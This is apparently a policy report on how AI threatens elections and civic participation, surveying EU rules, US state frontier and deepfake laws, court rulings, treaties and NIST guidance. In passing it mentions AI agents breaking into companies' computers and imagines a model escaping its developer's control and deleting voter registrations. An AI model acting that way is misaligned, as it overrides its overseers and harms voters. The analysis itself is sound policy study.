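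Since 2024, the Commission has published advice on how to carry out the election duty. In November 2026 it opened a consultation on an update that addresses generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The French presidential election, due in April 2027, will be an early test, coming about three months after ChatGPT's new duties begin.

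### Are the risks to democracy too vague?

The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) welcomes the Code's references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation but considers them too vague to be useful. It wants the Code to have a separate category for civic discourse and elections, as the Digital Services Act does, and to name particular harms. Its examples include fake calls that discourage people from voting, false information about voting procedures, forged election records and smear campaigns against civil society groups. It also complains that only 11 percent of participants in the drafting came from civil society, while nearly half came from industry.

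EPD writes that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also mentions democratic processes. This oversight doesn't weaken EPD's case much, because a company has to consider the examples in Appendix 1.1 but can then decide that none of them is systemic for its model.

The Code does not prescribe methods, on the grounds that the search for effective safety measures is "an evolving challenge" and that companies should develop targeted methods that reduce a risk without removing useful abilities. A company may also use an alternative approach if it can show that the results are at least as good.

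Research on persuasion supports this flexibility. A code written after the Cambridge Analytica scandal would probably have required tests mainly for personal targeting, which turned out to matter little. Researchers already disagree about whether chatbots are persuasive because they supply many facts, so a test written into the Code in 2025 could easily have been out of date by 2026.

But this is a reason to leave the methods open, and EPD mainly asks for the Code to name the harms. The Code could list false voting information as a risk that every signatory must assess and still let each company decide how to test for it. This would resolve most of the uncertainty in the Lyon example.

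Some of EPD's other proposals are weaker. EPD wants companies to restrict deepfakes and heavy personalisation in election contexts, which could block satire or a leaflet rewritten for first-time voters. It also suggests including AI tools for civic engagement under harmful manipulation. That would put a consultation tool like Polis in the same category as a disinformation campaign, and might discourage public bodies from using it.

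The Code's chairs recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. EPD wants the Commission to use the review to add more clearly defined risks and stronger safeguards.

### Rules for managing workers, not for replacing them

The AI Act's high-risk list covers AI used to recruit and manage workers, but not AI that replaces them. Suppose a company employs 300 people in a call centre. An AI system used to rank job applicants, monitor staff or choose 50 people to dismiss would be high-risk. But the employment rules wouldn't apply if the company replaced all 300 workers with a chatbot.

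The rules still offer some protection for workers' bargaining power. From December 2027, makers of employee-monitoring software will have to assess risks to workers' rights, such as an employer using the software to identify people who are organising a union. Separate EU legislation requires employers to consult workers' representatives before large-scale redundancies, whether or not AI is the cause. Neither rule prevents the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues predict.

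The Code comes closer to their concern, because its examples in Appendix 1.1 include economic security and concentration of power. A developer could decide that mass displacement of workers is a systemic risk, and it would have a good case that this risk is specific to highly capable models. It would then struggle to find a safeguard. The Code suggests measures such as filtering a model's output, training it to refuse certain requests and limiting who can use it. These can reduce misuse, but models displace workers through legitimate use.

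### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

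The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. The AI Office has also set up tools for complaints and for whistleblowers.

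*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and whether they had affected the EU. None of the reported questions was about manipulation or elections. This focus is understandable after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers, but it leaves the Code's provisions on manipulation largely untested.

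The Commission can act quickly when a rule is specific. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission used the DSA on the same day to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. The ban could also protect political participation, since such images are an effective way to harass women who run for office.

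Uuk also describes an open letter in which several organisations and researchers urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use inspections, fines and market bans where necessary. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check. The AI Office could check a developer's claims about manipulation by repeating the developer's persuasion test with participants it recruits itself. Paying them would cost little, so the main obstacle would be finding staff to run the experiment.

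## US state laws and international instruments

The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to assess whether their models could manipulate large populations. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the same kind of developer, but all three define catastrophic risk too narrowly to include harm to an election. More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, though judges have blocked several on free-speech grounds. A Council of Europe treaty explicitly protects participation in public debate, but its enforcement mechanisms are weak.

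### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

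The required frameworks and assessments concern only "catastrophic risk". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk must pass two tests:

- **Harm:** the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.
- **Conduct:** in that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

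Suppose a political consultant uses a frontier model to send two million Californians a false election date, and 100,000 of them miss the vote. Nobody is hurt, and a vote isn't property in the ordinary legal sense. Even if a court ordered a new election and counted its cost as damage, that cost would probably be far below $1 billion, since California's 2021 statewide recall election cost about $200 million. The campaign also doesn't meet the conduct test, because the consultant directs it and deceiving voters isn't one of the listed crimes.

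A worse attack could still meet only one of the two tests, conduct and harm. If a model escaped its developer's control, hacked the voter register and deleted 100,000 names, it would meet the conduct test but not the harm test. If the consultant's fake video of ballot-stuffing set off riots that killed 60 people, the deaths would be enough harm to qualify, but the case would fail the conduct test because a person had directed the model.

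SB 53 could still affect elections indirectly. Developers must publish any general restrictions on how people may use a new model, such as a ban on using it for political campaigning. Large developers also must not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so California might be unable to enforce a company's promise about manipulation, even if the company put it in the same document, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework.

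### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with its own term, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An amendment replaced it with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The wording quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) has the same two thresholds as California's. The amendment halved the number of casualties required but also required them to come from a single incident, so the definition is even less suited to a campaign of many small deceptions.

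The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
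| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Officials' regular review of the law | Which models and developers it covers | Any part | Any part |

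The New York and Illinois entries on reporting and reviews, and the Illinois audit date, come from versions that preceded the final laws: the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

These laws are most likely to be extended to elections through the reviews. California's Department of Technology must reconsider several definitions every year, but the definition of catastrophic risk isn't one of them. Officials in New York and Illinois could recommend adding large-scale voter deception, though their legislatures would have to agree. As the law stands, auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has met its duties on catastrophic risk, so they will have no reason to check whether its chatbot gives voters the right deadline.

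### What the deepfake laws prohibit

By June 2026, 31 states had election deepfake laws, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep* (2026). Twenty-eight of them require a disclosure, so a campaign there can usually keep running a fabricated advertisement if it adds a warning. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit certain deepfakes even with a warning. As of 30 June, federal law did not regulate such advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

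The details vary widely. Montana's law applies to advertisements within 60 days of the start of voting, and only if the sponsor knew or should have known that they contained a deepfake of a candidate or party. In Minnesota, sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election can be a crime, but only if the person knew it was fake and meant to harm a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. States commonly exempt news organisations, platforms and obvious satire, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

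Many of these laws protect candidates more than voters. Louisiana requires a warning on campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice, which would apply to a call like the fake Biden message. But a law about candidates would miss a case that Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) describe in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI during the June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. Montana's law wouldn't cover such footage unless it also showed a candidate or party. Maryland's newer law comes closer to addressing it, because it requires and empowers the state's election administrator to respond to credible reports of election misinformation, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*.

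An AI disclaimer doesn't always prevent confusion, either. Jones Walker's *You Believe What You See, And This Election Is Built Around It* (2026) describes an advertisement in a North Carolina state senate race that showed the Democrat Jessica Bichler, who owns a yoga studio, twisting into impossible poses. The advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, but supporters still asked her why she had agreed to be filmed. A few confused supporters don't show that labels generally fail, and some may not have noticed the disclaimer.

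### What the courts have decided

The First Amendment protects much false political speech. When a law singles out speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Election deepfake laws have fared poorly under this test.

| Law | What it did | Court decision |
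|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported | Struck down, August 2025 |
| California AB 2839 | Banned deceptive AI content about elections, with a label required for parody | Struck down, August 2025 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Regulated AI deepfakes during elections | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana | Banned undisclosed deepfakes in campaign advertisements | Blocked for one group and its organiser, September 2026 |
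| Minnesota | Made some deepfakes a crime | Free-speech claim by X left undecided |

The fullest reasoning is in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), in which Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2839. Christopher Kohls had posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, the judge held that California had turned first to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state couldn't say whether the video broke it, and thought a compulsory label would "kill the joke".

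A judge permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing Act 191 for similar reasons. She wrote that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says* (2026).

The Montana case suggests that a satire exemption may not be enough to remove the fear of enforcement. *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that a political group had sent mailers with AI images of Republican candidates waving pride flags. The state's commissioner testified that the mailers were exempt as satire. But he had also sent a warning letter, and several people had filed complaints, so the judge found that the group had good reason to fear enforcement. Her order lets the group and its organiser run their advertisements without disclaimers, but Montana can still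 enforce the law against everyone else.

These rulings also threaten laws that only require disclosure, since Montana's law allowed labelled deepfakes and AB 2839 allowed labelled parody. But a district judge's decision doesn't bind judges in other states, so most of the 31 states could probably still enforce their laws during the midterms. In Minnesota, the court paused X's free-speech claim while another challenge to the same law was on appeal, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

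Powers Gardner and Cleland would prefer that states punish narrow kinds of deception, regardless of the tool used. They argue that if a law defines AI narrowly, a forger can switch tools, and if it defines AI broadly, it may cover ordinary photo editing. Their approach has strong legal support when applied to false voting instructions. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The approach would help less if a realistic fake showed a candidate taking a bribe, because that lie isn't about how to vote. The candidate could sue for defamation, but the case would almost certainly outlast the campaign.

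### Has federal action displaced these laws?

No recent federal measure has overridden any of the three frontier laws or the deepfake laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these attempts is a statute.

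Federal pressure may still have influenced Colorado's legislature. The state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original act. The lawsuits may have contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses objected.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, helped to defeat one state deepfake law. According to Kohls's lawyers, the district court held that it overrode AB 2655, California's deepfake removal law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) confirms that the judge struck the law down, but the lawyers' page also says, inconsistently, that the court never ruled on AB 2655. California appealed in September 2025, and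 the latest filing the lawyers list is their side's brief of March 2026. In Minnesota, another judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides that state's law.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. In its original form, it would bar states from adding obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would preserve state rules for people who use or deploy AI, so most election deepfake laws would probably survive.

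After Democrats won both houses in November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. She may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

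### A treaty that protects public debate

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. Article 5 requires each country that joins to have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. Countries must also seek to protect "individuals' fair access to and participation in public debate" and people's ability to form opinions freely.

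This language could cover nearly all the harms that state frontier laws leave out, and it applies even when nobody dies or loses property. It would cover false voting instructions and AI abuse that drives a school board member out of politics. It might also cover an identity check that kept people without documents out of a consultation, because it protects fair access. The convention also requires countries to assess AI's effects on democracy and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. It has no specific provision on job losses, so it would cover the loss of citizens' economic leverage only if a government chose to treat that as a threat to democracy.

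The convention's duties are weaker than its subject matter suggests. Where it says "seek to ensure", governments only have to make an effort. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but for other companies they may use "other appropriate measures" instead of its detailed obligations. They don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, which could exclude some of the surveillance that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

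Each country that joins the convention must have an independent body to oversee its compliance, and must report to a conference of member countries within two years of joining and regularly after that. The convention creates no court and no fines. If a government did nothing about AI-driven voter deception, the other members could criticise it and try to negotiate a settlement. A citizen who lost her vote would have to rely on whatever remedy her own country provided.

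The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. Signing alone doesn't bind a country to the convention's duties. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and that had not happened by the end of 2025.

### NIST's voluntary framework

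NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) mentions participation more directly than any of the three state frontier laws. Its examples of harm to society include "harm to democratic participation or educational access". But it doesn't define the harm further, suggest how to measure it or set a level at which an organisation should act.

The generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024 is more practical, with a list of 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. One risk is to information integrity, because generative AI makes it easier to produce content that blurs fact and fiction or feeds large disinformation campaigns. NIST's example is a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. NIST also warns that such content can erode trust in genuine evidence, which is the concern behind the liar's dividend.

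NIST lists "confabulation", or confidently stated errors, as a separate risk. Its profile therefore covers a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline, even though nobody meant to deceive. The EU Code's manipulation category, by contrast, requires strategic distortion. NIST also lists homogenisation, which is close to the worry that millions of voters will get the same framing from a few similar models. For all of these risks, NIST suggests measures such as testing, human review and recording where content came from, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate.

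A voluntary standard can gain legal force through other laws. Texas gives companies a defence under its general AI law if they substantially follow the NIST profile. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks, but only for catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation from NIST's framework, which could weaken its guidance on information integrity but leave the part on confabulation intact.

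### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, assesses the evidence for governments. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and its findings are not binding on developers.

On manipulation, they concluded that AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments. They found documented cases of real-world use but judged that it wasn't yet widespread. Later contests with debaters and canvassers showed that the first conclusion now understates what the models can do. The conclusion about real-world use needs more caution after a midterm campaign with almost 300 AI advertisements, though most of these were open caricature or attack rather than conversations designed to manipulate.

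Bengio and his colleagues expected AI to automate many cognitive tasks but reported that economists disagree about the effect on jobs. Some think new jobs will offset the losses, while others expect much lower employment and wages. The early evidence Bengio and his colleagues described agrees with the Yale and Stanford studies. It shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

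The chapter on human autonomy covers whether people can still make informed choices and act on them. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept a system's answers without checking them. Both effects could influence a voter who lets a chatbot fill in her ballot, but they are changes in individual skills and habits. Even if all citizens thought for themselves, officials might no longer need to listen to them, so evidence about autonomy can't replace evidence about political voice.

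## Whether harms to participation belong in AI risk frameworks

Most US states regulate fake campaign videos, but none of the major AI risk frameworks sets a level of job loss at which anyone must act. Some researchers see such gaps as a failure of AI safety. Others would have election officials, labour ministries and the public handle most harms to participation, but neither view is right about every harm.

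### Which frameworks cover which harms

In the table, "named" means a framework mentions the harm or something that clearly includes it, and "assessed" means it also recommends measuring the harm. "Threshold" means a developer must act when a model reaches a set level of ability. "Duty" means a law, treaty or code requires someone to act.

The developers' columns cover their safety frameworks and compliance documents, but not their usage rules. The EU column combines the AI Act, the Code of Practice and the Digital Services Act.

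| Harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU | US states | Council of Europe | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Named | Threshold | Absent | Duty | Absent | Weak duty | Named |
| Wrong voting information | Absent | Absent | Absent | Duty (largest services) | Absent | Weak duty | Assessed |
| Synthetic content | Named | Absent | Absent | Duty | Duty (31 states) | Weak duty | Assessed |
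| Overloaded consultations | Absent | Absent | Absent | Possible duty, if forged | Duty (California) | Weak duty | Named |
| Labour displacement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Threshold, in part | Named | Absent | Weak duty | Absent |
| Reduced engagement | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named | Absent | Weak duty | Named |

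Some of these marks are judgement calls. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions the global balance of power, which is only part of what people mean by concentration of power. NIST mentions labour markets only as an example of effects that go beyond any single AI system.

The frameworks best cover harms in which one person uses AI to deceive or manipulate others. These harms leave evidence that an enforcer can examine, such as a fake recording or a chatbot conversation. Job losses and falling engagement come from millions of ordinary decisions, so no single piece of evidence captures them. The frameworks that cover the most harms also impose the weakest obligations. The Council of Europe's convention covers six of the seven harms, but it only requires governments to "seek to ensure" results. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois bind developers but cover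 none of the seven.

*AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, argued that attention should shift from elections to longer-term dangers, including a concentration of wealth and power that would preserve "only the façade of democracy". Most of the frameworks have not shifted their attention in this way.

"Assessed" appears only in the column for NIST, whose framework is voluntary. Yet it would be sensible to measure the least understood harms before deciding what to do about them.

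### Harm without a harmful output

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make the fullest case for including these harms in risk frameworks. They mainly argue that outputs that are each acceptable can together cause harm, as the thousand honest letters about a bus route do. Testing the model more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the problem.

Better-trained models could reduce only some harms to participation. Harms that come from AI's low cost and large scale, such as floods of comments or the replacement of workers, would persist however well developers trained their models. Other harms, such as flattery and a narrower range of arguments, come from the training itself. Developers can address these, but making answers more varied may also make them less consistent.

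Their example of concentrated power belongs to the second kind. If the United States cuts a country off from GPS, the country knows it is under pressure. But a government that buys an AI system to advise its officials may not notice that it is also getting the developer's views about which requests and arguments are legitimate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that customers can often adjust a model or use an open one instead. The danger is therefore greatest for governments without the expertise to do either.

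The other main argument for including these harms is that AI safety depends on working institutions, because regulators who can't keep up with their paperwork can't enforce rules on weapons or cyberattacks either. This is a good reason for safety researchers to care, but a state with a few overloaded agencies is still far from being unable to regulate.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues moderated their argument as they revised the paper. In the February 2026 draft, they wrote that safeguards on models could not adequately reduce these risks. By late March, they accepted that such safeguards can reduce the individual harms that contribute to these risks. They now argue that developers should keep testing models and that someone should also test institutions.

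### What a test of an institution would measure

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating institutions before AI overwhelms the real ones. LLMs would play the citizens, and researchers would observe how a comment process or a legislature performed. They want to know, for example, at what volume staff can no longer identify the useful comments, and how much variety of opinion disappears when most people rely on the same model.

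Such a simulation has an advantage over any real consultation because the researchers know what the citizens want. For the bus route, they could create 1,000 residents, 200 of whom need the bus, and ask a simulated official to estimate how many need it from the letters she receives. Her estimate should be close if only those 200 write, but it could be far too high if all 1,000 write with an LLM's help. After measuring the error, the researchers could add a question about how each sender gets to work and run the simulation again to see whether the error shrinks.

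A good test would also record how long the decision took, whose letters nobody read, and whether a fact known to only one person reached the official. Sometimes a simple calculation is enough. If an agency can read 2,000 comments and picks them at random, the comment from the nurse with the gas-heated clinic has a 50 percent chance of being read when 4,000 arrive. To keep her chance at 50 percent or higher, the agency has to change its procedure once it receives more than 4,000 comments, regardless of which model wrote them.

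The main weakness is that simulated residents share the biases of the LLM behind them. They might answer the question about commuting honestly where real people would exaggerate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore want researchers to check simulations against real data. An agency could help produce that data by offering an AI drafting tool to a random half of the people it invites to comment. Without such checks, simulations are probably better for comparing two procedures than for predicting when either will fail.

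Developers' own tests, such as Google DeepMind's (2026) manipulation experiments, measure how a conversation affects an individual, but not how public debate changes when millions of people use the same chatbot.

### Thresholds for public bodies

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also borrow capability thresholds from developers' safety frameworks, but they would apply them to public bodies that use AI, and they call them Institutional Safety Levels. In their example, a court uses AI to draft internal research memos. If the AI began to recommend bail or sentences, the court would have to tell the people affected, keep full records of the AI's reasoning, require a person to approve each recommendation and allow appeals. To draft legally binding text with AI, it would need an outside audit or advance permission. The public would have a say in setting the thresholds. If nobody could measure a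 capability reliably, the court would choose stricter safeguards.

These levels would suit decisions made inside government, because a court can control the AI it uses, but an agency can't control the AI that citizens use to write to it. For citizens' letters, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest credentials that let senders prove they are real people without revealing who they are. These credentials would answer some objections to identity checks, but they wouldn't reduce the number of honest letters.

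Enríquez and colleagues endorse a simpler rule from the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, who would keep LLMs away from formal democratic processes but use them to support informal public debate. The rule wouldn't require measuring a model's capabilities, but it is hard to apply to consultations because a resident may draft a comment at home while chatting with an LLM, and the agency must then formally consider it.

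### Four objections

The first objection is that nobody can isolate the cause of a fall in participation. Suppose turnout among young people falls by three percentage points over two elections. Chatbots might have given them wrong dates or replaced conversations with friends who vote, or the candidates might not have interested them. If young people used five companies' chatbots, nobody could say how much each had contributed. A company required to reduce a risk also needs to know whether its measures are working, and turnout figures wouldn't show that.

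Supporters of including these harms can reply that risk frameworks are meant to prevent harm before it happens. Developers test whether a model can help make a biological weapon without waiting for an attack. Similarly, researchers could randomly assign unregistered people to use a chatbot, then check official records for who registered. This reply is convincing for persuasion and wrong deadlines, where the effect comes from a conversation that researchers can study, but much weaker for a slow decline in engagement over ten years.

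A second difficulty is that there is no agreed unit for measuring severity. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose an Incident Severity Score that combines the judgements of groups such as engineers, civil society organisations and affected communities. In the third and fourth years of their plan, the score would become compulsory for automated political advertising, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters. Committees representing these groups could demand changes or shut a system down. But Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that powerful groups might manipulate the weighting, that the score may not capture losses such as eroded civic trust, and that it still needs to be tested on real cases.

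Lost votes would be a workable unit for measuring the harm from wrong voting information, though interpreting the count would still require judgement. If wrong deadlines cause 250 people to miss a vote, it may matter whether those people are scattered across a country or all live in one Spanish-speaking neighbourhood. Counts of deaths and dollars require the same judgement, and lawmakers use them anyway. For consultations, lost votes would be a poor unit because the harm may be that the agency never learns a fact.

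The third objection is that private companies would have to judge political speech. A threshold for persuasion gives a company a reason to make its model argue less well about politics, and someone has to decide which arguments count as manipulation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues themselves worry about developers' values in government, which supports this objection, because asking the same developers to protect democracy could give them even more power over it.

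The best reply is that companies already make these decisions. OpenAI bans political campaigning with its products, while Anthropic allows honest campaign material. Leaving the subject out of their safety frameworks doesn't stop companies from making these decisions, and may mean that they explain them less. Companies could also limit a framework to politically neutral tests, such as whether answers about voting are correct and whether rival candidates get equal help. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that the public could write some of the rules. They cite work in which representative groups drafted principles for models. These models did about as well on safety as models with developers' principles, and showed less bias.

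The last objection is that other authorities are better placed to act. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 researchers, funders, advocates and others for *AI and Democracy: Perspectives from an Emerging Field*, which distinguishes old problems that AI makes worse from new ones. Better enforcement of civil rights and competition law may be enough if AI mainly automates discrimination or monopoly behaviour, but governments may need new oversight powers if it makes persuasion possible on a new scale.

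Taiwan offers an encouraging example of a response that didn't rely on developers. In 2024, after deepfake advertisements impersonating public figures had spread on social media, the government brought together 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms. Their recommendations included making platforms liable for such advertisements, and a law followed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. This before-and-after comparison can't prove that the law caused the fall, but no developer's framework has a comparable result.

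OpenAI used a version of this objection when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond but says that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He has a point, because only the developer can test a model before release, and it usually has the best records of how people use it afterwards. An election office can't correct a wrong deadline it never sees, so it makes sense for developers to test their chatbots for wrong voting information and send the errors to election officials, who know the rules and can warn voters.

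A more general argument against new rules is that societies adapt without a plan, as they did to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that institutions may now have years rather than decades to adapt, and that AI could weaken those same institutions. The point about speed is fair, but the claim about weakened institutions assumes much of what the two sides dispute.

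### Labour displacement, the hardest case

Suppose a bank buys a chatbot to replace 300 call-centre workers. As a result, the bank saves money, customers may get answers sooner, and the workers lose their jobs.

Withholding the model might not save the jobs either, because a developer's decision about one model matters only until someone else offers a substitute. If the developer's closest competitor is six months behind, the bank can buy a similar chatbot six months later. If several companies already sell equally good ones, the bank hardly has to wait.

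The political harm is also a less direct effect of AI than the job losses. If the 300 workers find jobs in which employers need them just as much, they may keep their bargaining power. In Kulveit and colleagues' forecast, people lose influence once companies and governments can do without most of them, which no single model brings about.

A developer could still write a capability threshold for labour displacement, such as a model performing 50 percent of office tasks as well as a trained worker. The difficulty is deciding what to do when a model reaches it. A company can block dangerous requests about biological weapons and still sell the model's other abilities, but blocking office work would remove much of what customers pay for.

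Tax policy may therefore matter more than release decisions. In the earlier tax example, the government lost either nothing or a sixth of its revenue from the same AI, depending on the tax rate AI owners paid. Governments could also give workers more say over how their employers introduce AI. Neither policy requires working out which model replaced which worker.

Even the strongest supporters of inclusion say little about this subject. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added the concentration of power through automation to their list of dangers only in the March draft. Only one of their seven recommendations, on limiting AI's autonomy in government, explicitly mentions replacing people.

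That recommendation does fit an AI framework, however. It would restrict how far AI can act on its own in public administration and other bodies that support democracy. If this kept people in jobs where a refusal matters, such as policing, it would protect one part of citizens' leverage, whatever happened to jobs in call centres.

Other proposals focus on measurement. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that governments monitor emerging risks and decide in advance what would trigger action. For example, a government could promise to review its taxes if labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to 55. Such a trigger would work much like a capability threshold, except that the government would have to act instead of the developer. Sahoo and Chhawacharia similarly want long-term tracking of AI's social and economic effects, and an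 annual review of the thresholds.

Governments would need better data for this. Many of the people Shevin, Born and Kirby interviewed thought that AI companies dominated the available data on displacement and that credible independent sources were lacking. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass lay-offs whether automation was a reason. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill that would require major companies to report lay-offs caused by AI. Both approaches depend on employers giving the true reason, and some may prefer to blame the economy.

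A risk framework could require every large developer to give a national statistics office anonymised figures on the tasks people hand over to its models, like those Anthropic already publishes for Claude. Employers don't have this information. The figures wouldn't show who had lost a job, but economists could compare them with payroll records. Labour displacement would then move from "absent" or "named" to "assessed" in the table, which is probably as far as a framework for developers can usefully go.

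### Disagreements of fact and of value

Some of the disagreement is about facts that research could settle. A trial in a real consultation could show whether officials learn less when more people write with an LLM. A mock influence campaign could show whether a company's monitoring works well enough to replace testing before release. Finding out whether people lose political influence when AI takes over their work would take longer, but researchers could check whether officials treat them differently from people who still have jobs.

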